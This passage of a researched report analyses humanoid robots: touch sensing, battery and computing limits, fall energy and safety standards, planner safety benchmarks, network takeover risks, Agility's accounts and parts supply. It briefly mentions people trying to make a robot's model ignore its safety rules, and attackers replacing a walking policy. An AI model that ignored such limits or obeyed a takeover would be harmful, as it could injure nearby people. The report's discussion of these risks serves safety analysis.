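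These results count against the third premise as Brooks applies it to touch, because they show that video can carry enough information about force for some tasks that people do largely by feel. They don't contradict the other premises, since people still rely on touch and the training data did lack it. The robots were also far from human dexterity, succeeding only about half the time even after separate training for each task. Holson says they might fail with a different table, light or sock. The policies also learned from demonstrations on the robot itself, rather than from the human video that Brooks was criticising.

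Later evidence is mixed. In April 2026, Xingdong Era, a Chinese company, claimed that its robot had peeled an orange by hand, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot, which had needed a tool. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports the claim but doesn't specify whether the hand had touch sensors, so we can't tell which side the result supports. Tesla has collected more than 500,000 hours of training data, according to Playtech.ro, yet Optimus can take days to learn a basic task. Brooks would expect that, but fragile hands or poor training methods could also explain it.

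Cameras are little help when the robot can't see what it is handling. In a reply to a reader, Brooks gives the example of reaching into the inner pocket of a bag, recognising several objects by feel and pulling out the right one. He is less clear about what would count as failure. In that reply, he says humanoid makers are betting on matching human dexterity at human speed, but in another he says that speed isn't his point and that current methods can't learn the tasks at all. The weaker claim, that robots without touch will be slow and clumsy at some jobs, is much easier to defend. A direct test would be to train the same policy with and without touch sensors, on tasks where the cameras have a clear view and on tasks where they don't.

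### Batteries

Take a humanoid with a 2-kilowatt-hour battery, of which it can use 90%, or 1,800 watt-hours. Assume that its computer and sensors draw 100 watts at all times, and that its motors draw 500 watts when it walks or lifts and 100 watts when it stands still. If it moves for three-quarters of the time, its average draw is

100 + (0.75 × 500) + (0.25 × 100) = 500 watts

and the battery lasts 3.6 hours. If the robot only stands, it draws 200 watts and the battery lasts nine hours. The same robot could honestly be advertised with either figure, so a claimed running time means little without a description of the work.

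Makers' claimed runtimes are closer to the working figure than to the standing one. *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025) lists four hours for Apptronik's Apollo and two for the much smaller G1, and calls batteries one of the main hardware limits on humanoids. In July 2025, DIGITIMES listed short battery life among Optimus's problems, along with overheating joints and short-lived transmissions.

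A bigger battery's added weight offsets some of the running time it provides. An eight-hour shift at 500 watts would need about 4.4 kilowatt-hours. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, which is typical for a lithium-ion pack, the battery would weigh 22 kilograms instead of 10. The legs would have to carry the extra 12 kilograms, which would increase the power draw and heat the motors more.

The way humanoids walk accounts for part of their energy use. People store energy in their tendons, especially the Achilles tendon, and reuse it in the next step. Brooks writes that most current humanoids have stiff legs and rely on motors. In a reply under his essay, someone apparently from Agility writes that older versions of Digit had fibreglass springs, but that better control now lets the motors imitate springs. Leaving out the physical springs makes the robot simpler to build and control, but electric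 motors lose some energy as heat when they absorb a step and again when they push off.

Swapping batteries is often more practical than enlarging them. Digit 4 charges for an hour after every two hours of work, so it takes three robots to keep two workstations busy. If a worker could swap the battery in a few minutes, two robots and three batteries would do nearly as much work, with the spare battery charging for an hour between swaps, and a battery costs much less than a robot. But a person or machine has to make a swap every hour, and a two-legged robot needs a second power source or a stand to keep it upright while the main battery is out.

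### Computing on board or elsewhere

Most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters, according to Kadam and Parsa. At two bytes each, 5 billion parameters take up 10 gigabytes, and the processor has to read nearly all of them from memory every time it computes a new chunk of movements. A small onboard computer that reads 200 gigabytes a second would need 50 milliseconds for this step alone. A desktop graphics card such as the RTX 4090, which reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second, would need about 10 milliseconds.

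The fast card, an RTX 4090, can draw 450 watts, almost as much as the whole robot in the battery example. At full power, it would cut the running time from 3.6 hours to 1.9, and restoring the lost time would take another 9 kilograms of battery. The card would draw less on average, because it would not run at full power between chunks, but the robot would also need fans to remove the heat.

Developers can run the model off the robot, which saves weight and power but adds network delay and makes the robot depend on its connection. π0.7 has to run this way when used with its image model. Parada notes that many robots must work without a network, which is the reason for Gemini Robotics On-Device 2. Another option is to use smaller models, and Kadam and Parsa describe a new group with fewer than a billion parameters. Humanoid developers often compromise by keeping balance control on the robot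 and running the slower, larger model elsewhere, so that a lost connection stops the robot's work but doesn't make it fall.

### Legs or wheels

Legs make all of these problems harder. Twelve of the G1's 29 joints are in its legs, and each can overheat or wear out. A wheeled base replaces these joints with a few motors that need almost no power when the robot stands still. Putting the battery and computer in the base also makes the robot more stable, because their weight is low down. A wheeled robot normally stays upright if it loses power, whereas a two-legged one falls over.

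Holson prefers what he calls "centaur" robots, which have arms and a head on a wheeled base, mainly because he considers them safer. Brooks predicts that over the next fifteen years most humanoids will also come to have wheels, along with one to three arms and often simple grippers, and that people will still call them humanoids.

The case for legs depends on where the robot has to go. Wheels can't climb ordinary stairs, and even a kerb or a raised door sill can stop a small wheeled base. A tall robot on wheels also needs a wide or heavy base to avoid tipping when it reaches forward, and a wide base may not fit between a bed and a wall. A legged robot can step sideways to keep its balance, or crouch to reach under a table. Parada argues similarly for whole-body movement in tight, cluttered spaces.

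Most of the paid work that humanoids do today doesn't need legs. Warehouses and car plants have flat floors, and their robots mostly move things between fixed points at waist or shoulder height. A wheeled robot with a lifting column could do many of these jobs, and it could carry a larger battery and have fewer parts to break. Legs are easier to justify in a house with stairs, but housework also needs slim, durable, sensitive hands that nobody yet makes in quantity. So a company that wants to sell robots soon has good reason to start with wheels and simple grippers, unless its customers' sites have stairs.

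## Making a walking robot safe near people

When something goes wrong with a factory robot arm, a worker can press the emergency stop. This cuts power to the motors, and brakes lock the joints. The arm stays in place because its base is bolted to the floor. The same button makes a two-legged robot fall over. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, point out that locking the joints doesn't solve the problem. A humanoid stays upright by constantly adjusting its pose, so engineers have to assume that any frozen pose is unstable. The study comes from a group Prather leads at IEEE, an international association of engineers.

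### How hard a humanoid falls

Prather and Keller put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. Take one that weighs 65 kilograms, with its centre of mass 80 centimetres above the floor. If it topples flat, the fall releases about

65 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 510 joules

If the robot stays stiff and pivots at its feet like a falling pole, its head hits the floor at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.63), or about 6.9 metres a second (25 kilometres an hour). From a lean of five degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds. That might be enough time for someone facing the robot to step clear, but probably not for someone kneeling beside it with their back turned.

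Collaborative arms, which work next to people without a fence, have to keep any contact far gentler than this. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published limits for them, ISO/TS 15066, which are meant to keep contact below the point where it starts to hurt. The limit for a brief blow to the chest is 280 newtons. The document treats the chest as a spring with a stiffness k of 25,000 newtons per metre. A spring that pushes back with force F has absorbed F²/2k of energy, which here is 280²/50,000, or about 1.6 joules.

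The falling robot releases over 300 times the energy allowed by the pain limit. Much of that would go into the floor and the robot's body, and a blow has to be well above the pain limit to cause serious injury. But even 1% of the energy would be three times the limit. Nearly all humanoids also have shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. Prather and Keller list only 1X and Clone as exceptions. They add that ISO's limits apply only to single arms, and that nobody yet knows what limits would suit a humanoid.

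### From a list of hazards to a tested robot

Machine builders start with a risk assessment, using the general method in ISO 12100. For a humanoid that moves totes, they would list every way it could hurt someone, such as by falling on a worker, trapping a finger between a tote and a shelf, dropping a load, or catching fire while charging. For each hazard, they estimate how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could get out of the way.

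ISO 13849, a standard for safety-related control systems, converts these estimates into a required performance level, from a (the lowest) to e (the highest). A falling humanoid could kill or permanently injure someone who has little chance of avoiding it, so the function that protects people needs level d if they seldom come close to the robot and level e if they work beside it all day.

Level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Industrial arms typically need this level for their most important protective functions, according to Prather and Keller. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, could still have up to 20 such failures a year. Most would hurt nobody, because a failed stop function can lead to injury only when someone needs the robot to stop.

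Before adding protective functions, designers try to remove the hazard or make it less severe. A wheeled base that stays upright without power nearly eliminates the falling hazard. On a legged robot, designers can reduce the weight, pad the shell or have the robot crouch when somebody approaches. Halving the height of the robot's centre of mass halves the energy of a fall.

Whatever risk remains needs a protective function, such as stopping when a person comes too close. How close is too close depends on how fast both are moving and how long the robot takes to stop. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, the robot walks at 0.5, and it needs one second to detect the person and come to a steady stance. Prather and Keller suggest, as an illustration, adding the robot's height, since it could topple in any direction:

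(1.6 + 0.5) × 1 + 1.6 = 3.7 metres

A robot with this rule would be safe, but it would stop whenever anyone walked down the same warehouse aisle, so it would get little done in a busy building. Makers can shrink the distance by making the robot slower, shorter or quicker to settle, but they still have to leave room for a fall unless they can show that the robot won't fall.

In the last step, validation, testers check that each function works. Prather and Keller propose tests in which people push a standing robot, load it unevenly or knock it over, and record how it recovers and how hard it lands. When they wrote in September 2025, nobody had published a standard test method specifically for humanoids. They also caution that a robot can do well in fixed tests and still do badly at a real site, because it may combine the tested actions in ways nobody tried.

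### A certified layer around a learned policy

A typical certified stop is simple. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person, and a small controller compares it with a limit. Two separate circuits can each cut the power, so one broken part can't disable the stop. Engineers know roughly how often each part fails, so they can estimate how often the whole system will fail. The controller's program is short enough for an inspector to check all of it.

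Engineers can't do this calculation for a learned walking policy. A robot can lose its balance on a wet floor with every sensor and motor working, because its training didn't cover that floor. Prather and Keller argue that failures per hour are a poor measure of this risk, since the chance of a fall depends on what the robot is doing and where. Carmakers face the same problem with automated driving, and Prather and Keller suggest borrowing the carmakers' method, which looks for situations in which a system that works as designed still does something dangerous.

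Testing can't easily replace the calculation either. To show with 95% confidence that a policy has less than one dangerous failure per million hours, a company would need to run it for about three million hours without such a failure, which would take a single robot 340 years of continuous running.

Builders therefore leave the learned policy uncertified and put a simpler layer around it. This layer limits the speed and force of each movement the policy proposes, or blocks the movement if a person is too close. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends pairing the VLA with hardware-specific controllers that prevent collisions and limit force. The company's models can also detect people and stop, but its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

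The approach works well on a fixed arm, which stays still when its safety functions stop it. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced in February that a testing company had certified its MR-1 arm, which can move at up to 10 metres a second and work without a fence. Sensors on the arm detect approaching objects and slow it down, and the company says all 47 of its safety functions meet level d.

On a legged robot, the safety layer can't simply cut the power. It has to command the robot to stand still or kneel, and both require the balance controller. That makes the balance controller part of the safety function, although engineers find it the hardest part to certify. ISO rules also require that a stop create no new hazard, but a robot catching its balance may have to step sideways or swing an arm, possibly towards the person it is stopping for.

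A partial solution is to certify a monitor instead of the policy. Roboticists often use the capture point, the spot where a walking robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. In the simplest model, it lies

v × √(h / g)

ahead of the centre of mass, where v is the robot's speed, h the height of its centre of mass and g gravity (9.8). For the example robot, it is 14 centimetres ahead at 0.5 metres a second and 43 centimetres ahead at 1.5. A small program could check many times a second that the capture point is within reach of the next step, and slow the robot down before it moves out of reach. Prather and Keller consider checks of this sort necessary but not sufficient, because they show that the robot could recover without showing how large a push would defeat it. They also suggest that when someone approaches, the robot should keep both feet on the ground and take a pose from which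 it would fall away from the person if the power failed.

### What the standards cover

ISO has not published a safety standard specifically for robots that have to balance. In its proposal for one, ISO explained that the standard for driverless trucks excludes such robots, the standard for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply in factories.

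| Standard | What it covers | Status | Gap for humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | Industrial robots | Revised in 2025 and current | No requirements for balance |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | First published in 2014; ISO has been revising it | Stability tests come from wheelchairs |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Committee draft in June 2026 | Excludes homes and public places |
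| ANSI/A3 R15.08-1 | Industrial mobile robots in the US | 2020 edition, reaffirmed in 2026 | Considers tipping only from a heavy or overextended load |

ISO 10218-1 also excludes robots in places open to the public, such as shops. R15.08-1 is the only standard Prather and Keller found that could apply to legged robots, mainly because it doesn't specify how a robot moves. A third part of R15.08, published in 2026, covers what companies using mobile robots must do to run them safely, according to ANSI, the American standards body.

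ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap for factories and warehouses. Its committee could not easily agree on what counts as a humanoid, so the standard covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include four-legged robots and wheeled ones that balance like a Segway. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and a later part will cover installing it at a site.

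The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by an operator. A humanoid that a person steers around a data-collection centre might fall outside the standard, even though it would hit someone just as hard if it fell on them. The draft also excludes household robots such as 1X's NEO, which ISO leaves to other standards.

Work on the ISO 25785-1 standard officially began in May 2025. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part and aim to publish it around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. Carole Franklin, director of standards development at the American trade group A3, told a humanoid robotics conference that this schedule is fast for a standard. The standard will still arrive well after the first large orders. In September 2026, four months before new European machinery rules take effect, Le Fil Robotique's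 *Robots humanoïdes* summarized a guide that examined five ISO texts meant to cover the safety of humanoids and legged robots. The guide found that ISO had published none of them.

China is working on its own standards. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft government plan to write at least 100 by 2028, covering safety, testing, terminology and interfaces. If the Chinese and ISO safety requirements differ, a manufacturer may have to design and test the same robot twice.

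Until these standards exist, each manufacturer has to make its own case that its robot is safe, and customers have no common test to check that claim. Prather and Keller want companies to keep gaining experience with humanoids near people while the standards bodies work on tests, with ASTM, another standards organisation, leading on test methods and ISO on safety limits.

### Digit's fenced work cells

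For now, Agility separates Digit from people by running it in an enclosed cell, so a fall can damage the robot and its load but is unlikely to hurt anyone. Digit received a safety approval in 2025 for work inside a cell, but that approval does not show that the robot can safely share a floor with people.

Agility's descriptions of the robot can obscure this distinction. In March 2026 its chairman told US senators that Digit handles materials "alongside human coworkers" (Shelton (2026), in *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*). Three months later his co-founder Jonathan Hurst told investors that the next model, Digit 5, would be able to walk out of its fenced area. Demaitre reported that Hurst also called safety the biggest obstacle to adoption. A fenced cell takes up floor space and limits the robot to work that can be brought to it.

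Agility calls Digit 5 "cooperatively safe". The robot will use Halos, NVIDIA's safety system for robots, and Agility is the system's first partner. Digit 5 will lift up to 22.7 kilograms, 40% more than the current model, which makes it harder to keep people safe if it falls. A box of that weight at a height of 1.2 metres would add about 270 joules to the fall, or about half the energy that the example robot releases on its own.

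Shelton told the senators that the public deserves "a solid safety argument backed by data". Agility's 65,000 operating hours are a start. If nobody was seriously hurt in that time, they support a claim of fewer than one serious injury in about 22,000 hours, or roughly 11 years of full-time work. That is far short of the million hours of level d, though the two figures count different things. Because barriers kept people away, the hours are also very little evidence of what Digit would do near someone who walked up to it.

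### Near misses and the Figure lawsuit

Public evidence about humanoid accidents consists mostly of videos and press reports, which rarely include how many hours the robots had run without trouble. In February 2025 a Unitree H1 lurched towards spectators behind a barrier at a festival in China, and its handlers pulled it back. In another video from that year, an H1 hanging from a frame thrashed its arms and legs. Its owner said the team had started a whole-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. A policy trained only on a floor may respond to the missing contact as if the robot were falling, making larger and larger corrections that have no effect.

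Neither video seems to show a serious injury, but both show why a safe distance has to allow for sudden movements as well as falls. A robot can also be dangerous without losing its balance, because an arm strong enough to lift a heavy box can hit hard.

In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California. He alleges that he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that Figure dismissed him days after he made his most detailed safety complaints. Figure told CNBC that it dismissed him for poor performance and would prove in court that his claims are false.

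The dispute over his dismissal is for the court to settle, but engineers could check the claim about force by having the robot strike an instrumented dummy and comparing the result with known injury limits. Published measurements of that kind would help buyers more than either side's account.

### Unsafe plans and misread instructions

A robot can carry out every movement correctly and still hurt someone because its plan was bad. For example, a robot asked to clear a worktop might move a pan of hot oil to the edge of a table, within a child's reach. A certified layer that checks speed and distance would not stop this, so prevention depends on the planning model recognising the danger.

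ASIMOV-2.0, a set of tests from Google DeepMind, measures whether models can reason about physical safety. It has three parts, according to *ARC* (2026), a paper on governing robots. The first tests whether a model can judge the likelihood and severity of an injury from a description, image or video. The second tests whether the model's decisions stay within the limits it is given for a particular robot, such as a maximum force or reach. The third tests whether it can detect a risk developing in a video. The tests use generated scenes because staging real ones would be irresponsible.

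*ARC* reports that when models had to consider the robot's limits, the physics and the images together, every leading model broke the limits at least 30% of the time. These models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025.

Newer models do much better on Google's related tests. eesel AI lists the scores that Google published with Gemini Robotics ER 2, its planning model, in July 2026:

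| Model | Following safety instructions | Human proximity (1 metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

ER 1.6 did worse than two general-purpose models on both tests, so a model designed for robots is evidently not safer by default. ER 2 replaced it after about four months. Google says ER 2 stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume work only once the area is clear.

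A score of 93% is still far below what a protective function needs. If a worker came within a metre of the robot ten times an hour and the model misjudged 7% of those approaches, it would make a mistake about every 86 minutes. Some of those mistakes might be unnecessary stops, and live video would give the model several chances to detect the person. However, eesel AI reports that the streaming version of ER 2 accepts only one image a second. At that rate, someone walking at 1.6 metres a second could cross the one-metre zone between two images.

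Timing is also a problem with hot liquids. Google reports that ER 2 can identify key moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of just under a second. In that time, a full cup of boiling water could overflow onto someone's hand.

In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind forbids customers from using its robotics models for safety-critical work, including anywhere a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury. Read strictly, the ban would rule out most work in which a full-sized humanoid moves freely among people, unless other safeguards prevent a malfunction from hurting anyone.

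The safety report for Gemini Robotics 2 introduces another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, of how the planner behaves when it controls a VLA. Parada says the test measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when unsure. According to eesel AI, Google put the scores in the technical report but left them out of its launch announcements. A buyer would learn more from the share of unsafe actions the planner allowed than from the claim that ER 2 is Google's safest robotics model.

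Refusing to continue a task can be unsafe. If a robot is carrying a pot of boiling soup when a child runs into the kitchen, it is too late to refuse the task, and stopping suddenly might spill the soup. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) criticises tests that only ask a model to accept or refuse a task, and includes the choice between recovering alone and handing over to a person. Handing over can take too long, because a remote operator who needs 30 seconds to respond can't prevent a fall that lasts 1.2 seconds.

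People may also deliberately try to get a robot's model to ignore its safety rules, a risk that Google DeepMind's On-Device model card lists.

### Robots on a network

Taking over a humanoid can be more dangerous than taking over a chatbot account because the attacker also gets cameras, microphones and a body that can hit someone. Shelton told the senators that security researchers had found a flaw in a Chinese humanoid that allowed remote takeover, and a feature that continuously sent operating data to a distant server. The robot was on sale in the US for less than $20,000. Agility competes with Chinese makers, so Shelton has an interest in raising the subject, but he was citing two published papers, not Agility's own tests.

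A security flaw can affect every robot that runs the same software, and an attacker may be able to exploit it on all of them in one day. Mechanical faults such as a worn gear usually affect one robot at a time. Researchers have paid less attention to security flaws than to falls and collisions. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most dealt with physical safety, with fewer on cybersecurity or standards.

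If a separate certified layer runs on its own hardware and accepts no commands from the network, it limits what an attacker can do. An attacker who controlled the planner could still send the arm to the wrong place, but could not make it exceed its speed limit near a person. The layer doesn't fully protect a legged robot, because makers update the walking policy over the network, and an attacker who replaced that policy could make the robot fall.

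## Making robots in quantity at a price buyers will pay

Once a company has written a program, another copy costs almost nothing. AI models cost more to run because each user takes up computing time, though one data centre can serve many users. But each additional robot needs its own motors, gears, cameras and battery, and people have to assemble, ship and install it. The parts alone for Digit 5, Agility's next humanoid, will cost about $150,000.

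### Agility's accounts

Agility went public by merging with a SPAC, a shell company that raises money from investors to buy a business. The merger required a public filing called an S-4, which contains the first detailed accounts of an American humanoid maker.

Agility had $1.8 million in net sales and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025, as Crowe reported. In *Agility Robotics*, an investor's analysis of the filing, Sankar (2026) calculates that about $1.55 million of this came from robots sold outright. One buyer paid $210,000 each for five robots. If the others sold for the same price, Agility sold about seven. Rental income was at most $213,000, equal to 25 months' rent for one robot at Agility's current quoted price.

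Agility plans to rent out Digit 5 for $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 setup fee, or sell it for $200,000 plus $20,000 for setup and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. The table uses the company's own assumptions for one robot over five years.

| | Rented | Sold |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $535,000 | $400,000 |
| Parts | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Delivery and installation | $15,000 | $15,000 |
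| Servicing | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Left over | $295,000 | $160,000 |

Each rented robot contributes $59,000 a year toward research, offices and other overhead, so Agility would need about 2,400 of them to cover a loss as large as 2025's. The company projects about 800 Digit 5 robots in service in 2027, 7,000 in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035.

Renting brings in more money than selling, but the money arrives later. After servicing costs are deducted, it takes about 21 months of rent to cover the cost of the parts. Agility's order for 1,000 robots is a three-year rental contract worth about $300 million, so the company would have to spend $150 million on parts before most of the rent came in. As the robots go into service, the customer will also receive warrants, which are rights to buy Agility shares. Agility will have to subtract the value of the warrants from its reported sales.

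The assumed five-year life is uncertain too. In 2025 Agility reduced the book value of its equipment, most of it robots at customers' sites, by $2.8 million. Sankar suspects older models were leaving service early. If a rented Digit 5 lasted only three years, it would leave about $121,000 instead of $295,000.

Agility also raised less money than it had planned. In June it expected about $620 million from the merger, including $420 million from the SPAC's trust account. By the shareholder vote on 2 November, the expected total had fallen to about $465 million, with only $164 million from the trust (Turoczy, 2026, *Agility SPAC merger approved, with Nasdaq trading expected November 5, 2026*). A SPAC's investors can take their money back before a merger, and these investors evidently withdrew most of the trust money. The parts for 1,000 rental robots would use about a third of the $465 million.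 A lender could cover much of that, but Agility has never borrowed against its robots, and it would have to repay the loan even if customers did not renew after three years.

The plan depends on cheaper parts. Agility's targets are $75,000 per robot once it builds 1,000 a year and $30,000 at 10,000 a year. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates that each doubling of production cuts costs by about 20%, as happened with solar power. At that rate, the 3.3 doublings from 1,000 to 10,000 robots would bring $75,000 down to about $36,000. Reaching $30,000 would require a fall of 24% per doubling, which is ambitious but within the range of 5% to 40% that Todd gives for other industries.

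So far the cost of parts has gone up. Agility's finance chief, Jennifer Hunter, put the parts for the current Digit 4 at $125,000, Demaitre reported, so the parts for Digit 5 will initially cost about 20% more. Cheaper parts also wouldn't reduce the cost of a technician's visit. If the parts fell to $30,000 and nothing else changed, installation and servicing would cost three times as much as the parts over five years.

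### The cost of an hour's work

Renting a Digit 5 costs about $107,000 a year, with the setup fee spread over five years. That is about $54 an hour if the robot works one shift, or 2,000 hours a year, and about $18 an hour if it works three shifts on 250 days, or 6,000 hours. Buying the robot lowers these figures to about $40 and $13 an hour, but the buyer takes the risk that it wears out early.

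American workers who move materials by hand earn a median of about $18 an hour. Sankar estimates that payroll taxes and benefits, or a staffing agency's markup, raise the employer's cost to between $24 and $28. By his figures, a month's rent for the robot equals the cost of about 330 hours of human work, or roughly two shifts. A warehouse that runs one shift for half the year can't use the robot for that many hours, however well it works.

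The robot's battery also limits its working hours. With charging breaks, Digit 4 can work at most 16 hours a day, or 5,840 hours a year if it runs every day. Demaitre gives the same figure for Digit 4 and about 22 hours for Digit 5, apparently meaning hours of work per day. At 22 hours a day, Digit 5 could reach 6,000 hours in about 273 days.

Sankar's comparison treats an hour of Digit's work as equal to an hour of a person's. A fairer figure includes the robot's speed and the help it needs:

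cost per person-hour of work = (C / H + h × w) / s

- C is the yearly cost of the robot, and H is the number of hours it works in a year.
- h is the human time it needs per hour of work, and w is the hourly cost of that person.
- s is the robot's speed as a fraction of a person's.

The next table assumes that the robot needs three minutes of help an hour, from someone who costs $26 an hour.

| Speed relative to a person | One shift (2,000 hours) | Two shifts (4,000 hours) | Three shifts (6,000 hours) |
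|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $55 | $28 | $19 |
| Half | $110 | $56 | $38 |
| One third | $164 | $84 | $57 |

Speed affects the cost of a robot's work far more than human help does. Three minutes of help an hour add only $1.30 to the hourly cost, while halving the robot's speed doubles the cost of the same work. Even on three shifts, the robot has to work at about three-quarters of a person's speed to match the cost of a $26-an-hour worker.

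Digit's record at GXO suggests a much lower speed. If it moves about ten totes an hour there, Digit 5's rent on one shift would come to more than $5 a tote, compared with about 14 cents for a person who moves 180 an hour. This may overstate Digit's cost per tote, since the work at that site may not keep it busy and nobody has published what GXO pays. Still, the gap shows why a buyer should ask for the price per tote as well as per hour.

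Finding out how fast Digit would be at a new site is expensive too. According to Sellers, employers pay about $500,000 to test the robot in their own operations through Agility's trial programme. That is nearly as much as renting one robot for five years.

Forecasts of much cheaper robot labour assume that robots will cost less and rarely be idle. The investment bank William Blair projects that humanoids could cost less than $10 an hour to operate by the early 2030s, if the price of a robot falls from about $100,000 to between $20,000 and $30,000. Todd calculates that a $10,000 robot working around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour, before maintenance, electricity and computing. On one shift, the same robot would cost about $1.67 an hour, which would still be very cheap if it could do the job.

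### Why Chinese robots cost less

The average humanoid shipped in the first half of 2026 sold for about $29,600, and Chinese companies made nearly all of them. But a Chinese robot for factory work can cost much more. EMSNow's *Humanoids are Hitting the Factory Floor. Is the Technology There?* puts UBTECH's Walker S2 at around $180,000, close to the price of a Digit 5. UBTECH also rents it out for $5,000 a month, which works out to $30 an hour on one shift, before any setup fee.

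The low average comes mainly from smaller robots, which makers sell to laboratories, schools and entertainers. Unitree's G1 runs for about two hours on a battery, and its basic version has no working fingers. A company that wanted a G1 to move totes would have to add hands, train or buy the control software, and arrange its own repairs. The rent Agility charges includes software and maintenance, and the price of a Digit 5 also has to cover the safety equipment meant to let it work outside a cell.

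Chinese makers have cost advantages. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that Chinese suppliers, robot makers and customers often work in the same industrial districts, so they can test and change a part quickly. Chinese parts makers also accept lower profits and invest heavily in new capacity. In the market for four-legged robots, Chinese companies have undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600.

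Competition pushes prices down further. About 150 Chinese companies make humanoids, according to The Next Web's *Agility Robotics is reportedly going public via a $2.5B SPAC deal* (2026), and most buyers are not yet satisfied with the robots. Some companies may therefore be selling at prices they can't sustain.

### Gears, magnets and other parts

Actuators and joints make up more than half the cost of building a humanoid, according to William Blair. They could also limit how many robots the world can build. Denain and Rivière estimated this limit by dividing the world's yearly output of each part by the number that a fairly simple humanoid needs. For example, factories make about 3 million precision planetary gearboxes a year and this humanoid needs six, so there are enough for about 500,000 robots a year.

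| Part | Humanoids a year that current world output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary gearboxes | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal gearboxes | 500,000 |
| Strain wave gears (harmonic drives) | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

These are upper limits, because they assume that every part goes to humanoids rather than to machine tools or robot arms. Even so, 500,000 is about ten times the rate at which makers shipped humanoids in the first half of 2026, by IDC's count. Gearboxes aren't what limits production now, though they could limit it later.

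Humanlike hands would lower the limit. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot with hands as complex as those of Tesla's Optimus could need at least three times as many gearboxes. (They give Optimus about 50 actuators per hand, but each hand has 22 degrees of freedom, so 50 is more likely the total for both.) Finger gears are also much smaller than those in other joints, so existing factories may not be able to make them in large numbers. Robots that only lift boxes can avoid the problem with simple grippers.

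Batteries are plentiful. The world makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of them a year, and a million humanoids with 2-kilowatt-hour batteries would use only 0.1% of that.

The motors in a humanoid's joints rely on strong permanent magnets made with neodymium, a rare-earth metal, and makers get these magnets mainly from China. Even with enough motor factories, a robot company could run short of magnets if China restricted exports. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), a Russian news report, lists limits on Chinese magnet supplies among the unsolved problems with Tesla's Optimus robot.

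American companies depend on China for more than magnets. IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) finds that Figure, Apptronik and Boston Dynamics still rely on Chinese motors, actuators and batteries, although they are trying to make more of their own parts. A US rule introduced in July 2026 partly bars foreign robots but doesn't end this dependence. IDC doesn't expect American makers to reach mass production before the end of 2028.

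Agility says it gets about 75% of Digit's parts from within the US. This need not contradict IDC, because the other 25% could include some of the most expensive parts, and a motor from an American supplier can contain Chinese magnets. Tesla, by contrast, approved the Chinese companies Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua in September as mass-production suppliers for Optimus, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*.

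### Starting a production line

A new production line starts slowly because engineers discover many of its faults only by running it. A bracket may fit in the prototype but jam in an automatic screwdriver, or a supplier's gears may vary more than the design allows. At first, one fault can stop the whole line. Output follows an S-shaped curve over time, climbing quickly as engineers fix the worst faults, then leveling off as the line approaches the capacity of its slowest station.

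Tesla is at the bottom of that curve. It cleared its old Model S and Model X line in Fremont in 46 days and has installed most of the equipment to make up to a million Optimus robots a year. Elon Musk told investors on 21 October 2026 that about 10,000 components and production details still needed work. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of delaying a robot, about 37% of robots would be built without a delay (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

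Musk expects Tesla to need at least a year to reach 20,000 Optimus robots a week. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) presents this as a target for the end of 2027, but Musk gave only a minimum time. In August Tesla was building several hundred robots a week. To go from 300 to 20,000 in a year, it would have to double its output every two months. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) notes that Tesla has not published its current output or a price. Musk has suggested a price of about $20,000, which iProfesional's *Así es el plan de Tesla para producir robots humanoides* describes as unconfirmed.

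Tesla's first robots off the line won't go to customers. The company plans to put 10,000 to 20,000 of them in an "Optimus Academy", where they will practise tasks and record training data. At 300 robots a week, building the first 10,000 would take about eight months. A rise in Tesla's production could therefore add very little to the number of robots doing paid work.

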